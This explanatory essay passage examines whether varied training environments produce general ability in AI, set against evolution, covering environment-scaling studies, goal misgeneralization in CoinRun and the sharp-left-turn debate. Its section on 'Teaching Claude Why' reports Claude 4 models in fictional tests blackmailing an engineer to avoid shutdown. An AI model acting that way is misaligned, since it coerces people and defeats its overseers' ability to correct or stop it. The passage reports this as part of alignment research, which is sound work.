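Developers now apply the same approach to language models that act through software. An environment might be a simulated online shop or a codebase with a bug to fix. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model from the Chinese company Meituan in tens of thousands of environments from more than 20 domains. Each update to the weights drew on several domains, and the developers added errors and unreliable feedback because real software has them.

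*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, automatically produces training tasks in large batches. Each task has a problem, an environment and a way to check the result. For coding, the company starts from public software projects and sessions in which employees or partners worked with a coding agent. It keeps the sessions that were very complex or that models handled badly. Choosing sessions that models handled badly makes the tasks harder, but it doesn't guarantee that they vary much.

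*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) tested whether training on artificial tasks improves performance on other tasks. DeepSeek took a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it only on artificial agent tasks. The model's scores rose substantially on three outside tests of tool use, so the training transferred to tasks that DeepSeek had not generated. But the experiment only compared training with no training, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the variety of the tasks.

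Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety more directly in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 environments, each a program that generates problems of one kind and checks the answers. In one, for example, the model sorts a list of numbers, and in another it solves a Sudoku. They set aside 50 environments at random for testing and trained models on up to 256 of the others. Models that trained in more environments consistently did better in the 50 test environments.

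Zeng and colleagues then used all 400 environments to train a small model that had stopped improving. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its earlier training raised the average by only 0.49 points, even with more than three times as much computation. Two things besides variety contributed to this difference. The new environments added harder problems once the model got 90% of the current hardest ones right, and the model had little left to learn from its earlier training data.

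A fairer comparison keeps the number of problems the same. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained one group of models on 20,000 problems of a single kind, and another group on 20,000 spread across four kinds. All the training problems concerned code, but the models trained on four kinds did better on two sets of mathematics problems. More data can't explain this result, although four kinds of problem may have been more likely to include one that helps with mathematics.

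*EnvFactory* (2026) trained models of three sizes in 50, 75 or 85 environments and found that training in more environments made them better at using unfamiliar tools. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which the paper describes as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so we would expect a smaller second gain even if each new environment helped equally.

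### When more environments do harm

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained agents that work from images and found that performance did not reliably improve with more kinds of environment, and sometimes fell. The researchers used up to 200 environments but kept the total computation fixed, so each environment got less training as the number grew, much as the tuning in Hubinger and colleagues' formula gets spread over more situations.

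Training in one environment can also interfere with training in another. Zhu and colleagues compared the gradients from different environments. If two gradients point in opposing directions, a change to the weights that helps in one environment hurts in the other. To see how much this interference depends on images, they made text-only versions of the same environments. They then compared separate models, each trained in one environment, with a single model trained in all of them.

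| Version | Average score of separate models | Average score of one model | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4 | 69.5 | 1.3% |
| Images | 48.4 | 43.2 | 10.7% |

The specialists did better in both versions, as they often do in the biological experiments. The rules were the same in both, so conflict between the rules can't explain the larger drop with images. Models often failed to work out the environment's state from an image, and training in different environments may have changed that skill in conflicting ways.

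Zhu and colleagues next chose environments by the abilities each required. They had a language model break recorded attempts into steps, such as identifying a target's position, and arrived at 72 core abilities. They then added environments one at a time, favouring those that needed abilities not yet covered and avoiding those that were redundant or whose gradients conflicted with the rest. Thirty environments covered all 72 abilities, and training on them gave better results than training on all 200.

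These results are consistent with the small-network experiments, in which the number of tasks and the differences between them had separate effects. They are less informative about search, because a model can do better in many new environments by learning a single useful habit, such as checking its answer before submitting it. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* reports that language-model agents often fail when an environment's rules change, and reliance on such habits would explain this.

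### What competence at many goals requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can reach many goals must have learned a model of how its environment works, and that others can recover this model from its choices. They started from an agent that already had this ability, rather than asking what varied training produces.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two possible actions and that the probabilities of their effects never change. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best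 possible chance, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70% of the time. Someone can estimate that figure by letting the robot choose between two goals, each of which involves pushing the door 100 times. The robot achieves the first goal if the door opens at most r times, and the second if it opens more than r times. A competent robot will choose the second goal when r is low and the first when r is high, switching when r is close to 70.

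If p is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and p̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives the largest possible error when p is 0.5.

| Longest goal (n subgoals) | Failure rate of 0.1 | Failure rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.032 |

So even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The model can still be inaccurate for rare events. If p is 0.001, n is 501 and δ is 0.1, the error can be about 0.002, twice the probability itself. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are another exception. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover any information about these probabilities from such an agent's choices,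 even if it always chooses perfectly.

They also tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem applies to any agent that is competent enough, however it was built, so it doesn't settle whether a capable agent searches or relies on stored answers. An enormous table listing a good action for every situation and goal would satisfy the conditions, and one could recover a model of the world from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

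The theorem also doesn't require varied training, or even a varied world. The agent must be good at many goals, but it can pursue all of them in one unchanging environment. Adapting to new environments also requires knowing what causes what. Two things that always change together may be equally useful for prediction, but if the environment changes, it matters which of them causes the other. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can reach every goal in one environment without knowing which is the cause.

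They suggest that their result could remove the need for theories in which uncertain food supplies or complex social lives produced advanced cognition, because an animal that had to navigate to different goals, and might die if it failed once, would need a model of its world anyway. This is a fair point about what such an animal would need, but it doesn't explain why selection made some lineages, and not others, competent at so many goals. The variability selection hypothesis and its rivals try to explain that difference.

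### The wrong goal in new levels

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed that an agent's abilities can carry over to a new setting when its intended goal does not. They used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

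Training on more levels of the same kind does not solve this problem. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as any Procgen game needed to close the performance gap between old and new levels. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This figure overstates how well the agent pursued the coin, because an agent running to the right will pick up many coins that happen to be in its way.

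Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test, and that placing it at random more often helped further. In the other 98% of levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish between them. An agent that runs to the right can miss the reward only in the 2% of levels where the coin is placed at random. Those levels play the same role as the cold, dry period in the example of fur and waterproofing.

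Researchers have found no general rule for how much variety is enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread across the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to get coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept using location as a guide even after they varied the cheese's position within that corner. It stopped only when the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

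Some training leaves the intended goal ambiguous. In another maze, the reward was always a yellow line, so the agent could not learn from its training whether the colour or the shape mattered. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when that goal and the intended one do not match perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

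Goal misgeneralisation does not require an agent to search or plan, so it is poor evidence that training has produced a mesa-optimizer. The CoinRun agent, for example, may have had only a strong habit of moving right. When the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going in all 114 trials.

### Which alignment training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in Anthropic's language models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly to achieve a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the models' training against harmful behaviour had used ordinary conversations, without the software tools available in these scenarios. The researchers think this gap was the main cause, rather than a reward for bad behaviour.

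Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. This reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. However, training on examples so similar to the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits.

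A very different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant never had to resist temptation itself. This set of about 3 million tokens (pieces of words) reduced bad behaviour in the test as much as the largest set that resembled the test, which had 85 million. The model trained on it also did best in the audits.

This success depended more on what the answers taught than on how different the examples were from the test. To produce the advice, Claude wrote a first response and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour in the test was 19%, hardly better than before any of this training.

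Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, also reduced the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%, even though this material contained no examples of the test. In one set of experiments, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work. They tried them mainly on two sizes of Claude model and can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

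They also tested variety more directly, by changing the setting of ordinary safety training while keeping the users' requests the same. They added descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the request, and gave the model longer and more varied background instructions. The model's behaviour in the blackmail test and similar scenarios improved slightly but significantly faster. The irrelevant tools may have helped for the same reason as the moved coins. In the original training, the model had almost always practised good behaviour with no tools present, and the new examples had it practise good behaviour with tools present too.

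## Where does the comparison between evolution and training fail?

Evolution and training differ in several ways that affect how much variety general ability requires. A large network can store answers far more easily than an animal can inherit them, so it probably needs more variety before a general method becomes worthwhile. But developers can choose tasks deliberately, and language models learn from text written by people who were already flexible, which may reduce the variety needed. Some critics argue that training doesn't correspond to evolution at all.

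### Averages and extinction

Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward over a mixture of tasks, whereas a lineage's success multiplies across generations. Suppose one strategy scores 1 on 95% of tasks and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.9 on all of them. Training favours the first because its average is higher, but a lineage that used it would die out the first time a whole generation faced one of the other tasks. Training therefore creates less pressure to handle rare conditions than evolution does, and developers may have to include those conditions more often than they occur in nature.

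But rare failures count heavily in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, much as they do in evolution. The model predicts the next word of a text, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Minimising this loss maximises the geometric mean of p. Suppose one model gives the next word a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.0001 in the rest, while another always gives it 0.8. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, but its geometric mean is only 0.57, so pretraining favours the second.

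Death also makes learning more dangerous for animals. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, model the probability that an animal is alive at time t as

p(t + 1) = p(t)[1 − α(1 − c(t))],

where c(t) is how often it performs correctly and α is how much mistakes affect survival. If α is 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time from birth has an 89% chance of surviving 20 steps. One that is right only 10% of the time has a 15% chance. A network that fails at first loses some reward and tries again. Learning can therefore be worthwhile for a network in conditions too steady to favour it in an animal, so in this respect training needs less variety.

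### Mixed batches and long sequences

Developers usually mix tasks together, so a network keeps being trained on old ones. A lineage experiences environments one after another and may spend thousands of generations in one. In Kouvaris and colleagues' simulations, populations that spent too long in each environment could produce only one or two of the three forms that selection had favoured.

Mixing tasks during training lets a network learn from all of them at once, so less of the variety is wasted. It also keeps reinforcing stored answers that would decay in a lineage that no longer used them. This second effect probably matters more for general ability, because a general method has less of an advantage over a long list of answers if the list never decays. The network may therefore need more tasks before a general method replaces the list.

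The contrast between meeting conditions in succession during evolution and all together during training is weaker in practice, because a species spread over many valleys meets several conditions at once and developers often train in stages. Shuvaev and colleagues found that a network with starting weights suited to handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits.

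Future systems may also learn in sequence. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, considers it very plausible that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will keep learning while it works, as people do, and use what it learns early in a problem to help with the rest. Mixing would then protect its older knowledge only if developers made it revisit old tasks.

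### The genomic bottleneck

Brain tissue uses energy, and genomes have little room to store ready-made answers. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls the storage limit the "genomic bottleneck". The human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Specifying the target of one connection takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if all of it described the brain.

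The table compares this with a worm, whose genome could list every connection between its neurons, and with Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from 2024. The figure for Llama is calculated at 16 bits per weight.

| What is stored | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Connections among a worm's 302 neurons | 90,000 |
| Worm genome | 200 million |
| Human genome | 6 billion |
| Weights of Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 trillion |
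| Connections in a human brain | 3,700 trillion |

The human genome must therefore hold rules for wiring a brain rather than the wiring itself. Zador suggests that the bottleneck may select for more generic rules, which are more likely to work on new problems. For example, the parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing have quite similar wiring.

Training does not have the genome's information bottleneck. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who defend the evolution analogy, accept this in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection could add only a handful of bits to the genome per generation, while gradient descent adjusts billions of weights after each batch. In their example, genes could not encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection sometimes produced people who cared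 about honesty for its own sake. A network can instead store a huge number of conversational patterns. If this is right, networks need more variety than evolving lineages do before selection or training favors a simple general method.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether an artificial bottleneck could help. As a genome, they used a small network that took the labels of two neurons in a larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to its weights, used the small one to generate new starting weights, and repeated the process.

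A genome 322 times smaller than the digit-reading network gave it 94% accuracy before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. But the same network then learned to recognise clothing slowly, and the researchers think it had overfitted a simple task. Compression was more useful with colour photographs of objects such as cats and aeroplanes. When the researchers transferred only the first layer to a network for reading house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, while a direct copy needed 4.8. Transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

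In one experiment, a simulated cheetah had to learn to run. Without compression, it often moved by tumbling or sliding on its back. With a genome about a fifth of the network's size, it learned only ordinary running. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed network adapted much faster, because the uncompressed one had to unlearn tumbling and sliding.

The simulated cheetah had trained under only one level of gravity, so compression provided some of the robustness to stronger gravity that varied training might have provided. But stronger gravity is a modest change, and the artificial genome copied what the large network had learned, which a real genome can't do.

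The genomic bottleneck also limits only what an animal inherits. An individual can learn many habits during its life, so a small genome doesn't guarantee general ability. Zador suggests that the small size of the human genome may be useful rather than unavoidable, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large. But much DNA is repetitive, so a longer genome doesn't necessarily hold more instructions for the brain.

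Networks are also limited in how many steps they can take before answering. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and performs about 500 operations in sequence for each token. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the "wild guess" that the models of 2024 were mostly huge collections of fairly shallow memorised patterns. By August 2025, they thought newer models seemed less shallow. A model that reasons in writing can take many more steps, which makes general methods easier to use and may reduce how varied training must be to favour them.

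### Starting from human text

Networks usually start with random weights instead of inherited structure, which increases the variety they need in training. Wang notes that they have only weak inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others). Zador argues that training has to do the work of both evolution and learning, and that "supervised evolution" would be an equally accurate name for supervised learning. One system that answers questions about images was trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second would need nearly four months without sleep to get that many.

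Human text, by contrast, reduces the variety a model needs in its later tasks, because it contains solutions from a vast range of domains, often with the reasoning that led to them. Early humans had no such resource. Byrnes notes that sharing ideas and listening to them were each pointless without the other.

The same head start makes general ability harder to recognise, because a model may have read a solution it seems to have worked out. Text may also fail to pass on the abilities of the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model doesn't have to become drunk to predict what drunk people say. In their interview, Eppe and Oudeyer discuss social abilities that come before language. Infants can guess what other people are trying to do and offer to help while they still understand few words.

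Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, separates three parts of intellectual progress: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. Text provides many ideas. The models publicly available at the time could judge ideas to some extent, but couldn't permanently revise what they knew based on their own conclusions. Byrnes expects later systems to do all three in any domain. If so, they could produce some of their own variety, as human culture does.

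### Choosing the tasks

Developers can arrange conditions to teach a model something, whereas evolution has no such purpose. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to breeding dogs. Breeders control an animal's surroundings and choose which behaviour to reward. Dogs have stronger hormonal responses to human faces than wolves do, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Developers have even more control than breeders, who must wait for useful mutations, because gradient descent adjusts every weight.

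Developers can choose what to vary, which should reduce the variety that training needs. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agent by moving the coin in just 2% of its training levels. A lineage would have to wait for the climate to separate two conditions that usually occur together. Developers can also hold back some tasks, compare several models on them, and keep the best one, whereas natural selection can't test animals on future environments. If developers repeatedly select models this way, however, the tasks they held back become part of the training.

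Researchers can separate only the conditions they have noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that simulating the lives of early humans would not reproduce human values, partly because biologists have probably missed at least one vital cause. They think even rerunning evolution from the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results.

Byrnes makes a related point by imagining a designer, Ev, who gives humans their innate drives and tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, where they work well. Ev returns today to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, and people behaving in ways that Ev could hardly have predicted in detail. The tests did not cover these conditions because humans had not yet created them. A capable AI system could likewise create situations outside its training, no matter how carefully its developers chose the tasks.

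### What does evolution correspond to?

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) rejects the comparison between evolution and training altogether. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted event in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new domains while its good behaviour does not. Soares compared it with human evolution, in which people became able to reach the Moon but never came to aim for as many descendants as possible.

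Pope thinks AI training is much more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Evolution makes one small change to a species after each generation has taken billions of learning steps, and most of what the animals learned is lost when they die. Developers don't train AI this way. Byrnes also prefers to compare training with a lifetime, and matches the two as follows.

| In nature | In AI development |
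|---|---|
| Genome | Code for training and running the system |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | Trained system |
| Evolution | Engineers, perhaps with an automated search over a few settings |

On this view, the ancient African climate is a poor guide to choosing training tasks, and the experiences that make a child flexible would be a better one.

Pope attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution makes one. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Pope doesn't see a similar amount of learning going to waste in AI. One training method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, but later researchers removed almost all of the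 inner loop and got about the same performance.

Pope concludes that the breadth of human abilities came from generations of people expanding their "training data", not from a small change to the brain. If the same is true of AI, its abilities should broaden only as its training data does. If the evolution analogy holds instead, enough variety might produce a general learner that then goes far beyond its training. The small-network experiments support something in between. Networks switched to general methods once they were trained on enough tasks, but each method worked only for one family of problems.

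Pope's argument depends on knowing the mechanism behind human progress, and nobody knows what started it. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, but only humans have built so much on it, and Boyd and Richerson's model suggests that the necessary kind of copying rarely gets started.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that knowing the mechanism wouldn't make the evidence from evolution worthless. He reasons that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic success, we would be more confident that AI would develop smoothly and keep its intended goals, so what actually happened should make us somewhat less confident. Mowshowitz adds that AI systems which improve AI research or collect their own training data would resemble people teaching their children.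 Pope accepts that both activities could speed up AI progress, but expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans.

In a comment on the *Response*, Pope replied that the original essay criticized both treating the human leap as evidence for an AI leap and trying to rescue evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to provide detailed lessons, but thinks Pope focuses on how people transmit ideas and neglects how they select and build on them.

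Mowshowitz's objection shows that the human case is evidence, though not necessarily strong evidence. The objection is also more about sudden progress than about variety. Even if the analogy suggests that AI could advance abruptly, developers can't use it to estimate how many tasks that would take.

### A single case

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist calls evolution "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence". A single example shows that this can happen, but we can learn little from it about which circumstances mattered.

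Our ancestors lived through climate swings, but this may be only weak evidence that a variable climate was necessary for human intelligence. They must have lived through such swings if variability was necessary, but they might well have done so even if it was irrelevant, as many other lineages did. If the chance of that was 90%, learning that they did multiplies the odds that variability was necessary by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

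The evolutionary evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because only a lineage that became generally intelligent can ask how it happened. Everyone who asks will find that general intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. Our existence therefore doesn't show that the variability our ancestors met would usually be enough to produce general intelligence.

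Other intelligent animals provide better evidence than we do, since we could be here to ask the question even if they had never evolved. In slides on this problem, Carl Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all descend from an ancestor resembling a flatworm, so their level of intelligence seems relatively easy to reach from there. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach too. But the step from a crow or an octopus to a human may be very hard, or the shared ancestor may have had a brain that was unusually easy for evolution to extend. If intelligence depended on that unusual brain, a neural network's design could matter more than the variety of its training tasks.

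Researchers can rerun training but not human evolution. When Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on the same task, some learned to explore and others never did, a difference that a single run would not have shown.

### Trade-offs for any optimiser

Byrnes thinks people can reasonably use evolution to illustrate claims that are true of learning algorithms in general. These claims don't depend on whether evolution corresponds to training or to the engineers. A comment in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists several patterns that evolution and AI may share. For example, bacteria that resist antibiotics lose out to ordinary bacteria when there are no antibiotics. Levins's trade-off between conditions may apply to any system near the limit of what it can do.

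The choice between stored answers and a general method is another such trade-off. Suppose there are K kinds of situation that need different answers, and storing each answer uses s units of some resource. A general method uses G units to build and u units each time the system needs it, which happens n times. The general method is cheaper if

Ks > G + nu.

The inequality applies to both evolution and training, but a number that is right for one can be badly wrong for the other. If s is 1, G is 1,000 and nu is 200, the general method has the advantage when there are more than 1,200 kinds of situation. If storage takes a tenth as much, so that s is 0.1, that threshold rises to 12,000. A large network has a low s, and human text may lower G by supplying parts of the method. For an animal, fatal mistakes can make u very high.
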